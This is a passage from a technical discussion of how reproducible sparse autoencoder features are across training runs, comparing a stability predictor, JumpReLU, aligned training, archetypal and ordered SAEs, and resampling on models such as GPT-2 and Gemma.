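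The same predictor transferred to GPT-2 only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own ranges. It scored 0.772 with rescaling and 0.414, worse than guessing, without it. A predictor fitted on SAEs after 50 million tokens of training scored 0.697 on SAEs after a billion, so the stage of training also has to be similar.

The predictor's scores also rank features but don't give their probability of reappearing, because the fit gives stable and unstable features equal total weight even though stable ones are more common. The labels are noisy too, since a feature counts as stable only if it matches in both of the other runs, and one that recurs in 70% of runs has a 49% chance of doing so.

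### What each option delivers

JumpReLU and signed strengths have the best evidence on real activations for improving agreement between runs, since both did so with little loss in reconstruction quality. But neither shows which features to trust. A single JumpReLU run, for example, does not identify the 4% or so of its features that would rarely reappear in other runs. Scoring each feature requires repeated runs or a predictor.

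Making a dictionary better is a separate goal from making it reproducible. Aligned training seems to improve both reconstruction and agreement, while the multistep encoder improves one and worsens the other. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their pooled dictionary's success does not show that a single training run could do the same.

None of these changes can determine the angle of the directions in an evenly filled plane, because rotating the dictionary and encoder together leaves their losses unchanged, as it does the ordinary loss.

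Most of the changes combine easily with resampling, and a more reproducible training method would let more features pass the threshold. Methods that directly make SAEs agree are less suitable. Archetypal SAEs need a new starting point for each run, because otherwise part of their agreement comes from the shared starting point. Brzozowski and Chung describe another method, by Marks and colleagues, that trains two SAEs in parallel and rewards them for being similar. Agreement within such a pair is not evidence that a feature recurs, so a researcher would have to treat the pair as one fit and repeat it.

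Ordered SAEs still require matching because a feature's position is too imprecise to identify it across runs. On Gemma, the rank correlation between the feature orders in two runs was at most about 0.8, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 750 places among 4,096 features.

Fitting the predictor to selection frequencies from half-samples with new seeds would make its scores reflect changes in the data as well as the starting weights. Screening features with it beforehand would not reduce the number of training runs, because each new run tests every feature at once. It could save work on checks that handle features one at a time, such as Li's removal test.
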